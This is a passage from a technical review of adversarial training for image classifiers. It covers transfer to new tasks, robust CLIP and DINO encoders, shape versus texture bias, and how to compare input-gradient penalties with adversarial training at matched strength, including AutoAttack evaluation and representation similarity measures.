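On the shrunken images, the robust network did better on all 12 collections. Much of the gain with frozen features therefore comes from handling blur better. All six of Utrera and colleagues' new tasks also used small images that had been enlarged, so their results probably overstate the gain on ordinary photographs.

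The features may still differ, since coarse patterns are likely to survive both blur and attack. Salman and colleagues similarly suggest that a large budget teaches a network to ignore small differences that some tasks need. In their example, a single pixel of brightness δ determines the class, so a network trained with a budget larger than δ cannot tell the classes apart. But the results count against the idea that robust features are better for every task.

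Blur is not the only factor, because the best robust ResNet-50 was also a better starting point than the standard one for detecting objects in full-size photographs. Salman and colleagues also pretrained a network on Stylized ImageNet, which alters the textures in photographs so that a network can't rely on them. This network transferred less well than the robust networks on every task they tried, so ignoring texture does not by itself produce the gain.

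### Pretraining with penalties or noise

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, argued that regularization is what matters. They considered the set of all feature extractors f that a training method could produce, written F, and the best readout g for each. The largest gap between the losses on the old task S and the new task T is

$$d_{\mathcal F}(S,T)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big|\min_g L_S(g\circ f)-\min_g L_T(g\circ f)\Big|$$

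They proved that moving to the new task raises the loss by at most this amount. A penalty that excludes some feature extractors can reduce the gap or leave it unchanged, but cannot widen it. The formula does not include robustness. As Xu and colleagues point out, a network may be very sensitive to changes that never occur in either task's images, and this sensitivity makes it easy to attack but does not affect transfer.

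The theorem limits the gap between the tasks, not the loss on the new one. The main experimental measure has the same limitation, because it subtracts accuracy on the old task from accuracy on the new one. Suppose a penalty lowers accuracy from 95% to 85% on the old task and from 60% to 58% on the new one. The measure rises by eight points even though the network has become worse at both tasks.

Xu and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18 networks with various regularizers, then froze them and trained new readouts to test transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-10 to SVHN. Stronger weight decay and a stronger Jacobian penalty both improved the relative measure, while at high strengths they made the networks much less robust. Blurring the ImageNet photographs, or shrinking them and then enlarging them again, also improved relative transfer to CIFAR-10 and reduced robustness, as the resolution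 explanation predicts.

Most of the regularizers and image alterations, at some strength, gave higher plain accuracy on the new task than standard training, and a few beat adversarial training. The Jacobian penalty stopped helping when it was strong enough to harm accuracy on the original task. Some gain in transfer is therefore possible without adversarial training, and even without robustness.

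However, their Jacobian penalty applies to the hidden features, whereas the penalties that have come close to adversarial training in robustness apply to the loss or the logits. As with weight decay, a network can lower this penalty by rescaling, here by shrinking its features and enlarging the last layer's weights to match. Only the weight decay on the last layer discourages this. A new readout can also undo the rescaling, so shrinking the features should not by itself improve transfer. The experiment thus leaves open how a penalty that does make the network robust would affect transfer.

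To compare adversarial training with random noise, Utrera and colleagues pretrained one ResNet-50 on photographs with added Gaussian noise, limited to the same Euclidean length of 3 as the attacks. This network transferred better than the standard network on all six tasks, but worse than the adversarially trained ones. But the noise was a much weaker intervention. An ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 colour values, so random noise of length 3 typically moves it only about 0.008 in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The noise-trained network kept an ImageNet accuracy of 74.0%, compared with 57.9% for the network trained on 20-step PGD.

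A network trained on their one-step attack transferred almost as well as one trained on a 20-step attack. The one-step attack started at the clean image and used a single gradient, so training on it amounts, to first order, to an input-gradient penalty. This is a reason to expect such a penalty to produce much of the gain, though a perturbation budget of 3 may be too large for the linear approximation to hold.

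The evidence mainly lacks a transfer test of a network trained with an input-gradient penalty to be about as robust as an adversarially trained one. The two Swin-B networks that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained on ImageNet would suit such a test, because they have nearly the same clean accuracy and gradient size. One could freeze both networks and train new readouts on sharp and on blurred photographs. If the penalized network did clearly worse than the other on both kinds of photograph, smoothness would be a poor explanation of the gain.

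### Robust CLIP and DINO encoders

Many vision systems now reuse large encoders instead of ImageNet classifiers. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP learns its embeddings by matching images to captions, and DINO learns from images alone. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) made such encoders robust and tested whether their embeddings match people's judgments of which images look alike.

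They mainly used a method called FARE, which fine-tunes an encoder φ on ImageNet photographs without labels. It minimizes

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2$$

The attacked image's embedding had to stay close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. The attack budget was 4/255. The test measured whether the encoder agreed with people about which of two images was more similar to a third. NIGHTS contains synthetic high-resolution images, and BAPPS contains small, distorted patches of photographs.

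| Encoder | NIGHTS, original | NIGHTS, robust | BAPPS, original | BAPPS, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 85.1% | 91.1% | 69.1% | 74.1% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 (larger) | 81.7% | 87.2% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 90.2% | 90.9% | 71.5% | 74.4% |

These figures are for clean images. When an attacker altered the reference image by up to 4/255, the original encoders scored about 1% or less on NIGHTS, and the robust ones scored between 65% and 72%.

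Extra training on ImageNet cannot explain the improvement. With a perturbation budget of zero, FARE's loss would be zero from the start and the encoder would not change, so the gain must come from requiring stable embeddings. Blur cannot be the whole explanation either, because the NIGHTS images are sharp.

Robust CLIP's advantage over the original on NIGHTS was about as large in the bigger encoder as in the smaller one. The advantage was much smaller for DINO, which already agreed well with people's judgments. After further training on NIGHTS, robust CLIP was competitive with DreamSim, a leading similarity measure trained on the same data, but not clearly better on clean images. Without an attack, robust CLIP detected unsafe images about as accurately as the original. So the advantage in judging similarity without task-specific training persists in large encoders, but these results don't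 establish that robust encoders transfer better in general.

Robustness and human-like vision don't always go together either. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 vision models with recordings from primate brains and with human behaviour. Average agreement with the brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy, and average agreement with behaviour about 7%.

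LipSim provides some evidence on whether a constraint could replace adversarial training here. It is a 1-Lipschitz network trained to imitate DreamSim and then fine-tuned on NIGHTS. Croce and colleagues report that making it provably robust considerably reduced its clean accuracy, and that robust CLIP did better even without training on human judgements. But LipSim constrains the whole network at every input, which is a much stricter requirement than FARE's.

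A penalty at the training images would be a closer substitute for adversarial training. If the encoder keeps its original embeddings on clean images and is nearly linear within the perturbation budget ε, FARE's loss is ε² times the squared operator norm of the Jacobian, much as in Roth and colleagues' theorem. One could penalize that norm directly while keeping the clean embeddings fixed, and test whether agreement with people improves as much as it does with FARE.

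## Whether adversarial training moves networks from texture to shape

Robust networks are most sensitive to changes along the edges in a photograph, which suggests that they use shape. A more direct test uses an image whose shape and texture indicate different classes.

### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, introduced this test. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the textures of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The shapes and textures came from 16 categories, and four standard networks had classified all the source images correctly. A network's shape bias is

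$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

Shape bias is the number of images that a network assigns to the shape's category, divided by the number it assigns to either the shape's or the texture's category. Suppose a network assigns 200 of 1,200 images to the shape's category, 600 to the texture's category and 400 to other categories. Its shape bias is 200 out of 800, or 25%, because the other 400 images are excluded. If further training reduces the shape classifications to 150 and the texture classifications to 100, the shape bias rises to 60%, even though the network recognizes the shape in fewer images.

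People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while a standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of only 22.1%. Training a ResNet-50 on the altered textures of Stylized ImageNet raised its shape bias to 81%. The architecture can therefore learn to use shape, but classifying ordinary photographs rarely requires it.

### Adversarially trained networks on the test

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared standard networks with ones trained on PGD examples at a Euclidean budget of 3. Adversarial training raised the average shape bias from about 25% to 67%. They also tested the networks on silhouettes, which have no texture, and on photographs cut into squares and scrambled, which keep texture but lose most of the shape. These two tests used only photographs that both networks had originally classified correctly.

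| Network | Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on silhouettes | Accuracy on scrambled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Standard | 26.4% | 7.7% | 34.6% |
| AlexNet | Adversarial | 65.3% | 9.3% | 16.9% |
| GoogLeNet | Standard | 25.1% | 10.2% | 49.7% |
| GoogLeNet | Adversarial | 65.6% | 24.1% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 22.2% | 4.0% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 70.4% | 22.3% | 34.5% |

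The tests on silhouettes and scrambled images are useful because they involve neither style transfer nor a forced choice between cues. Like the shape-bias results, they suggest that adversarial training moves networks from texture toward shape, though AlexNet's gain on silhouettes is small.

Robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary photographs, and poor training alone might change which cues a network uses. To control for this, Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, included an underfitted network, which they stopped training on clean images once it was about as accurate as the robust ones. Their tests on Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, included stylized images and saturated images, in which they pushed pixels towards black or white to remove texture but keep outlines. The last three columns cover only images that the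 network classified correctly before they were altered.

| Training of ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 | Stylized | Saturated | Cut into four and shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 0% | 16.8% | 20.0% | 84.8% |
| Underfitted | 69.0% | 0% | 9.8% | 23.1% | 75.6% |
| Adversarial, 1/255 | 79.1% | 1.7% | 22.1% | 34.8% | 78.1% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 66.4% | 31.2% | 19.8% | 51.9% | 58.1% |

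The underfitted network did much worse than the robust ones on stylized and saturated images, so low accuracy does not explain the differences. But the gain on stylized images does not grow with robustness. Training at 1/255 gave a slightly larger gain than training at 8/255, although the 1/255 network had almost no resistance to attacks at 8/255. On Tiny ImageNet, a network trained on one-step attacks at 8/255 had practically no robustness to PGD but reached 15.1% accuracy on stylized images, about twice the standard network's 7.3%. The results on saturated and shuffled images depend much more on the perturbation budget.

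Using shape more did not make the networks better at handling unfamiliar images in general. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption such as noise and fog, Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy for ResNet-50 (from 56.9% to 48.8%) and GoogLeNet, and raised it only for AlexNet. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) cites *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) for the conclusion that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts generalization.

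Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those with a stronger texture bias were more accurate on ImageNet, but across different architectures, accuracy increased with shape bias. Twelve of the ResNet-50s were adversarially trained. Such networks combine high shape bias with low clean accuracy, so they probably account for much of the association between texture bias and accuracy among the ResNet-50s.

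### Shape bias without shape detectors

Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the number of units that detect whole objects, although one might expect a shape-biased network to have more. They labelled each channel (a group of units that share a filter) with the human concept whose location in images best matched the channel's activity. In GoogLeNet, adversarial training roughly doubled the number of colour detectors and added 34% more texture detectors, but it reduced object detectors by 20% and part detectors by 26%.

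They then switched off channels one at a time and counted how many shape and texture answers changed. In the robust AlexNet, the texture detectors mattered about equally for both kinds of answer. These "texture" detectors may therefore respond to little more than simple patterns, such as stripes, that can also form part of an outline.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a bias towards simplicity. Channels in the robust AlexNet each responded to an average of 22.4 concepts, down from 26.1. Adversarial training also smoothed the filters in AlexNet and GoogLeNet, reducing the average difference between neighbouring weights by about 40%, but this difference rose slightly in ResNet-50. AlexNet's smooth first-layer filters blocked most of the random noise that Chen and colleagues added to the images, although the network had never trained on such noise.

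None of this is unique to adversarial training. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on Stylized ImageNet also had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors than a standard one. Galloway and colleagues had seen smoother first-layer filters with weight decay. Chen and colleagues proposed penalizing rough filters or rough gradients to improve networks, but did not try it.

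### Fine detail as the rival explanation

Smooth filters suggest that adversarial training might not select for shape at all. It may suppress fine detail, and texture suffers most because it consists largely of fine detail. One can describe any image as a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry the coarse layout and high frequencies the fine detail. Zhang and Zhu removed one or the other from the Caltech-256 test images:

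| Training of ResNet-18 | Only low frequencies left | Only high frequencies left |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.8% | 16.5% |
| Underfitted | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Adversarial, maximum norm | 71.1% | 3.6% |

This difference is far larger than the one on stylized images. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, also found that adversarial training always lowered accuracy on images containing only high frequencies. XCiT vision transformers had been about 23% better than people on these images, but became slightly worse than people after adversarial training.

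Contrast may matter as much as frequency. Suppose that the stripes of a faint texture lie 4/255 above and below the average brightness, and that the two sides of an outline lie 100/255 above and below it. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can reverse the stripes but can only slightly weaken the outline. An input-gradient penalty also favours the outline, since a network needs steeper gradients to use a fainter pattern. Neither adversarial training nor the penalty discourages the use of high-contrast textures, such as a zebra's stripes. This would help explain why Chen and colleagues found more texture detectors in robust networks.

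Other ways of discouraging networks from relying on fine detail do reduce texture bias. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that adding blur, noise and colour distortion to the training images reduced it substantially without adversarial attacks. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) trained networks on a schedule modelled on how human vision develops. These networks had a higher shape bias than an adversarially trained network, which scored well below the human range. They also grouped images by abstract shape, while the adversarially trained and standard networks grouped them mainly by scene type. The comparison used only one trained network per method.

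A network can have a high shape bias and still depend on fine detail. The ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet handled almost every distortion better than a standard ResNet-50, but it handled blur worse. Geirhos and colleagues think the reason may be that the paintings used for the styles contain a lot of fine detail. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether a network with a high shape bias has learned to ignore high frequencies.

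### What a penalty should do

If robust networks have a shape bias because they lose fine detail, a network trained with an input-gradient penalty should have about the same shape bias as an adversarially trained network with equal clean accuracy and robustness. It should also do well on images with only low frequencies and fail on images with only high frequencies. If adversarial training favours shape for some other reason as well, the penalized network should match the adversarially trained one on the frequency tests but have a lower shape bias.

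Neither Zhang and Zhu nor Chen and colleagues tested a network trained with an input-gradient or spectral penalty, and none of the 32 ResNet-50s compared by Kim and colleagues was trained with one. The closest evidence comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, whose two robust Swin-B networks were about equally sensitive to edges, but edges can occur in textures as well as outlines.

Kim and colleagues cite a related result about penalties on hidden activity, *L1-induced activation sparsity shifts CNN bias from texture to shape* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2025). This kind of penalty makes fewer units active at once but does not directly limit how sensitive the network is to its input, so the result is weak evidence about the penalties that have come close to adversarial training in robustness.

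### Whether ordinary networks have a texture bias at all

Burgert and colleagues argue that the cue-conflict test creates much of the texture bias it measures. Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, while the shape occupies only part of it. The transferred textures also contain pieces of shape, such as the contours of small objects. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

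Burgert and colleagues instead suppress one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed away texture but preserved edges. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid. People kept 98%, 97% and 76% on the same three tests. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape (the small parts of an object) rather than texture.

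The answer seems to depend on how strongly a test suppresses each cue. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, also avoided style transfer. They smoothed images heavily within edges to leave only shape, and filled irregular cells with random pieces of the image to leave only texture. A ResNet-101 was 33% accurate on the shape images and 85% on the texture images, which looks like a strong texture bias. Across 43 networks, their measure correlated strongly with the cue-conflict score, so the older test at least ranks networks reproducibly.

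If Burgert and colleagues are right that standard networks have no texture bias, adversarial training cannot be removing one. But the experiments with shuffled pieces remain valid, since Burgert and colleagues use the same technique to measure reliance on shape. When Zhang and Zhu cut images into only four pieces and shuffled them, the robust networks lost more accuracy than standard ones, so they do seem to depend more on the overall arrangement. They may make less use of both texture and small, sharp parts of objects. This would fit the frequency results, because removing high frequencies also blurs edges, and it hurt the standard network much more than the edge-preserving filter did.

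### Background texture and the arrangement of parts

Background texture has a large effect on the shape-bias score. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) gradually faded this texture to white, and the shape bias of every network they tested rose steadily. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), ordinary ImageNet networks had a shape bias of 66% once the background was masked, almost the same as Chen and colleagues achieved with adversarial training on the original images. A shift from 25% to 67% may therefore mean only that a network has become less sensitive to the background, not that it has learned to recognize shapes.

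*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the effect of masking in 86 networks and then measured shape recognition in absolute terms. The researchers used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network scores only if it recognizes both pictures, so ignoring texture does not help. Guessing among the nine animals would score about 1%, and a standard ResNet-50 scored 16.7%.

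As the adversarial training budget increased, the cue-conflict score rose but the score on these pairs did not. Training on stylized images and keeping only the most active units in each layer had much the same result. This is the clearest evidence that adversarial training weakens the use of texture without improving the recognition of whole shapes. However, robust networks are less accurate in general, which could hide a modest improvement on a test that requires two correct answers.

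### Measuring shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues also object that, because shape bias is a ratio, a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. The cue-conflict images are also hard for people to read. They identified the shape in 78% of the images but the texture in only 42%.

They built a new test with separate shape and texture images from 20 categories, which people identified 99% and 87% of the time. For each image, they took one divided by the rank of the correct class among all 1,000, so a first place counts as 1 and a fourth place as 0.25. The average is the network's sensitivity to that cue:

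| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.564 | 0.569 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean norm, 0.05 | 0.668 | 0.550 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean norm, 3 | 0.496 | 0.501 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean norm, 5 | 0.432 | 0.506 |
| Adversarial, maximum norm, 8/255 | 0.531 | 0.504 |

All 12 adversarially trained networks were less sensitive to texture than the standard one, and nine were also less sensitive to shape. The other three had small budgets. On the cue-conflict test, by contrast, adversarial training raised the shape score more than methods designed to teach shape did.

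Kim and colleagues treat that rise as an error in the older test because they assumed in advance that adversarial training affects neither cue, which is the point in dispute. Their shape images may also disadvantage robust networks, since the images are white edges on a black background and thin lines are fine detail. Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on solid silhouettes from 4% to 22%. A robust network may well recognize silhouettes better than a standard network but line drawings worse, in which case no single score would describe how well it recognizes shape.

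## How to compare penalties and adversarial training at matched strength

The studies of superposition, transfer and shape bias did not include a network trained with an input-gradient penalty. Adding one is easy, but its results would mean little without a suitable penalty strength, since a weakly penalized network would differ from an adversarially trained one simply because the penalty was weak.

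### Why equal coefficients mean nothing

The perturbation budget ε is a distance between images. A penalty's coefficient λ sets how much the classification loss may rise for a given reduction in the gradient, so its value depends on the units of both. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, input gradients are 255 times smaller, and λ has to be 255 times larger to have the same effect.

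Different penalties don't share a scale either. When Roth and colleagues tuned their penalties to about the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, they got coefficients of 0.0003 for the global spectral penalty and 0.03 for the data-dependent one. They needed 0.3 for the data-dependent penalty on the larger WRN-28-10.

The first-order formula suggests a conversion between ε and λ, but that conversion is unreliable. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained Swin-B with a stronger penalty than the formula suggests, and it still gave less robustness than adversarial training. On ResNet-50 they used the formula's value, which worked with GeLU but not with ReLU.

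### What to match instead

Researchers can tune both methods until the networks agree on something measurable. The choice depends on the question:

| Matched quantity | Question it answers | Confound it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Which method gives more robustness for the same loss of ordinary accuracy? | Features may differ only because robustness differs |
| Robust accuracy | Do equally robust networks have the same features? | Clean accuracy may differ, and the match holds for one attack and budget |
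| Mean input-gradient norm | Does equal steepness at the images give equal robustness and features? | The scale of the logits, and the shape of the loss away from the images |
| Local Lipschitz constant, relative to the margin | Does equal smoothness across the whole budget give the same features? | The estimate depends on a search that may fail |
| Compute | Which method is the better use of a fixed amount of computation? | The networks may differ in both accuracy and robustness |

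Clean accuracy is the easiest measure to match because it doesn't depend on an attack. The match need not be exact if the mismatch biases the comparison against the conclusion. Roth and colleagues' global spectral network was two points less accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained one and also much less robust, so a closer match would hardly have helped it. A bigger problem is that networks can lose clean accuracy for different reasons. One may no longer rely on fragile features, while another, like Zhang and Zhu's underfitted network, may not have been trained long enough.

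Networks that match in robust accuracy at one perturbation budget may not match at another. The two robust Swin-B networks, for example, nearly match at 1/255 but not at 4/255.

The same two networks show why matching the mean gradient is not enough. The mean gradient's Euclidean length is 0.31 for both, yet their robustness differs. Gradients vary more across images in the penalized network, with a standard deviation of 0.67 compared with 0.44 in the adversarially trained one. The penalty also directly trains the network to have small gradients at clean images, so measuring gradients there overstates its smoothness. Matching gradients also leaves out the nonlinearity in the bound of Qin and colleagues.

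Using the largest gradient over the training data does not solve this, because it can be far below the true Lipschitz constant, as *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) points out.

The local Lipschitz constant measures how steeply a network's output can change in the region around each image. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) proves a local version of the guarantee for Lipschitz networks. If no class score changes faster than 1/r within a distance r of an image, and the correct class leads by at least 2, no perturbation up to r can change the decision. Of the methods tested, adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training (a variant that uses extra unlabelled images) gave the smoothest and most robust networks. But finding the steepest change within the perturbation budget requires a search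 much like an attack. If the search fails on one network because its loss is strongly curved, that network will look smoother than it is.

Methods trained for the same number of epochs can use different amounts of compute. With the same compute as adversarial training, the penalized Swin-B could have trained for about 159 epochs instead of 100. A fair comparison of compute should also include each method's tuning runs.

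### The scale of the logits

As the two-weight classifier showed, rescaling a network can change its gradients without changing its decisions. Dividing all the logits by ten also divides their gradients by ten, so the size of the logit gradient alone doesn't measure robustness. The loss gradient has the same problem, but it may grow when the logits shrink.

Suppose a classifier with two classes has a margin of 5 at some image, meaning that the correct logit is 5 higher than the other, and that the gradient of this margin has a length of 10. To first order, the decision boundary is 5/10 = 0.5 away. With the cross-entropy loss, rescaling the logits has these effects:

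| Logits | Margin | Gradient of the margin | Margin divided by gradient | Gradient of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 10 | 50 | 100 | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Original | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.067 |
| Divided by 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.378 |
| Divided by 100 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.049 |

Dividing the logits by ten leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but makes it look ten times smoother by the gradient of the margin and more than five times steeper by the gradient of the loss. The ratio of the margin to its gradient stays the same, so a comparison of smoothness should use this ratio, or the local Lipschitz constant divided by the margin.

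The scale of the logits can also cause an attack to overestimate robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a published CIFAR-10 network whose loss gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant before running the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate.

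The opposite correction can also be necessary. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examined a form of adversarial training that weights each example differently in the loss. The network seemed robust to ordinary PGD, but multiplying its logits by 10 during the attack gave PGD stronger gradients.

Both robust Swin-B networks were trained with label smoothing, which discourages very large logits, so their logit scales are unlikely to differ much. Confirming this would require comparing their margins.

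### A worked comparison with Swin-B

The published Swin-B results give two points for the penalty and one for adversarial training:

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, weight 1.2 | 77.78% | 51.58% |
| Penalty, weight 1.4 | 76.28% | 52.48% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 56.12% |

Neither penalized network has exactly the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained one, but a straight line between them gives an estimate of the penalty's robust accuracy at 77.20%:

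$$51.58+\frac{77.78-77.20}{77.78-76.28}\,(52.48-51.58)\;\approx\;51.93$$

The gap at equal clean accuracy is then 56.12 − 51.93, or about 4.2 points. The original gap was 4.5 points, so the difference in clean accuracy explains very little of it.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues produced the second network by training the first for another 30 epochs at the higher weight, so some of the change along the line may come from the extra training rather than the higher weight. This matters little for the estimate, because the gap is between 3.6 and 4.5 points if robust accuracy at 77.20% lies anywhere between the two measured values. Even with the extra epochs, training the second network took only about four fifths as much computing time as adversarial training.

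Matching the networks on robust accuracy is harder. Extending the line to 56.12% robust accuracy would put the penalized network's clean accuracy at about 70%, but the penalty may never make it that robust. In the published sweep, robust accuracy was highest at a weight of 1.4. One would instead have to weaken adversarial training, for example with a smaller budget, until the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy fell to about 52%. Its clean accuracy would probably rise above 77.20%, and the difference between the two networks' clean accuracies would measure the penalty's disadvantage.

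### Which methods to include

Adversarial training differs from a penalty at clean images in several ways at once. A comparison of only two methods cannot tell which difference matters, but additional methods can separate them:

| Training method | Alters the images | Searches for a harmful direction | Must classify the altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | No | No | No |
| Input-gradient penalty at noisy images | Yes | No | No |
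| Training on noisy images | Yes | No | Yes |
| Searched-direction penalty | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adversarial training | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The searched-direction penalty could be the version of Roth and colleagues' data-dependent penalty that perturbs each image. If it produced the same features as adversarial training while the two noise methods did not, the search would be the important part. If its features differed from those of adversarial training, a likely cause would be that adversarial training requires the network to classify the attacked image.

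Roth and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures of adversarial training and their data-dependent penalty. They found they could move gradually from one to the other, which they took as further evidence that the methods are equivalent. They measured accuracy on clean and attacked images, but the same mixtures would also be useful for checking whether features change gradually.

The noise methods need their own range of strengths, because random noise does much less damage than an adversarial perturbation of the same norm. A global spectral penalty or weight decay would be a useful addition because neither depends on the data. An ordinary network stopped early in training would also help by showing which differences come from low accuracy alone.

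### How to train and test the networks

Each method needs to be tested at several strengths, from one that barely changes the network to one that clearly harms its accuracy. Testing only one strength could be misleading because Srinivas and colleagues found that gradients look most like images at intermediate strengths. Bietti and colleagues plotted clean accuracy against robust accuracy, which makes it possible to match the methods at any point where their curves overlap. Features can be compared the same way by plotting shape bias or transfer accuracy against robust accuracy.

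The whole comparison should use both ReLU and a smooth activation such as GeLU, because an input-gradient penalty can fail with ReLU for reasons unrelated to features. Each method also needs its own optimizer settings, since identical settings could handicap one of them. For the Swin-B penalty, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues halved the learning rate used for adversarial training and started the warm-up phase at a rate ten times higher. For fairness, each method should get the same number of tuning runs, with settings chosen on images outside the test set.

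Starting every method from the same trained network, as Elimadi did with GPT-2 Small, removes differences that come from the starting weights. But it also makes the final networks more alike, because they may keep features of the original network. Some runs should therefore start from random weights, at least on a smaller data set.

The tests must be able to detect gradient masking. AutoAttack is a good minimum because it combines four attacks with different weaknesses. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes. One of these uses the classification loss, and the other is based on a loss that Croce and Hein designed to be independent of scale:

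$$-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 8, 3 and −2, where the first class is correct, the loss is −5/10, or −0.5. Dividing the logits by ten gives the same loss, −0.5/1.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that rescaling the logits does not affect FAB's result. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers. For all but two, it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten points.

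Running ordinary PGD as well as AutoAttack helps check for gradient masking. If one network's accuracy falls much further from PGD to AutoAttack than the other's, its gradients may be masked in a way that makes PGD less effective. On CIFAR-10, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' penalized network lost 7.1 points and the adversarially trained one lost 6.8, so there was no sign of extra masking in the penalized network.

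The full design, with five methods at five strengths, two activations and five random seeds, would need 250 training runs, and a single 100-epoch run of Swin-B took about a week on eight V100 GPUs. Researchers could avoid most of this computation by first running one seed at every strength, on a smaller network, and repeating only the settings that match. They would then need to check that the match still held on average across the new seeds.

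### How different is different?

Networks trained by the same method differ if their random seeds differ, so a difference between methods is meaningful only if it is larger than the differences between seeds. To measure those differences, the networks themselves must be trained with several seeds. Elimadi used three seeds for the autoencoders used to measure each language model, which shows how stable the measurement is but not how much two standard models trained with different seeds would differ.

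With five independently trained networks per method, there are 25 pairs of networks from different methods and 20 pairs from the same method. One can subtract the average distance in the same-method pairs from the average distance in the different-method pairs. If the method made no difference, every division of the ten networks into two groups of five would be equally likely to give the largest result. There are 126 such divisions, so the true one would give the largest result by chance less than 1% of the time. With three networks per method, there are only ten divisions, so even the largest possible result would occur by chance one time in ten.

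The choice of distance matters as well. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, used the difference between seeds as a baseline to test several measures on BERT, a language model. They removed more and more of the smallest principal components from the last layer's activity until the distance from the original exceeded the distance between seeds. They also measured how well a linear readout could still judge the sentiment of a sentence, where guessing would give 50%:

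| Measure | Components removed before it detects a change | Readout accuracy by then (originally 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

Linear CKA failed to detect a large loss of useful information. PWCCA, which compares the most strongly correlated directions in two layers, was more sensitive to this loss but was also strongly affected by random variation. It measured a larger distance between the seventh layers of two networks that differed only in random seed than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. Orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one layer's activity to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, did reasonably well on both tests.

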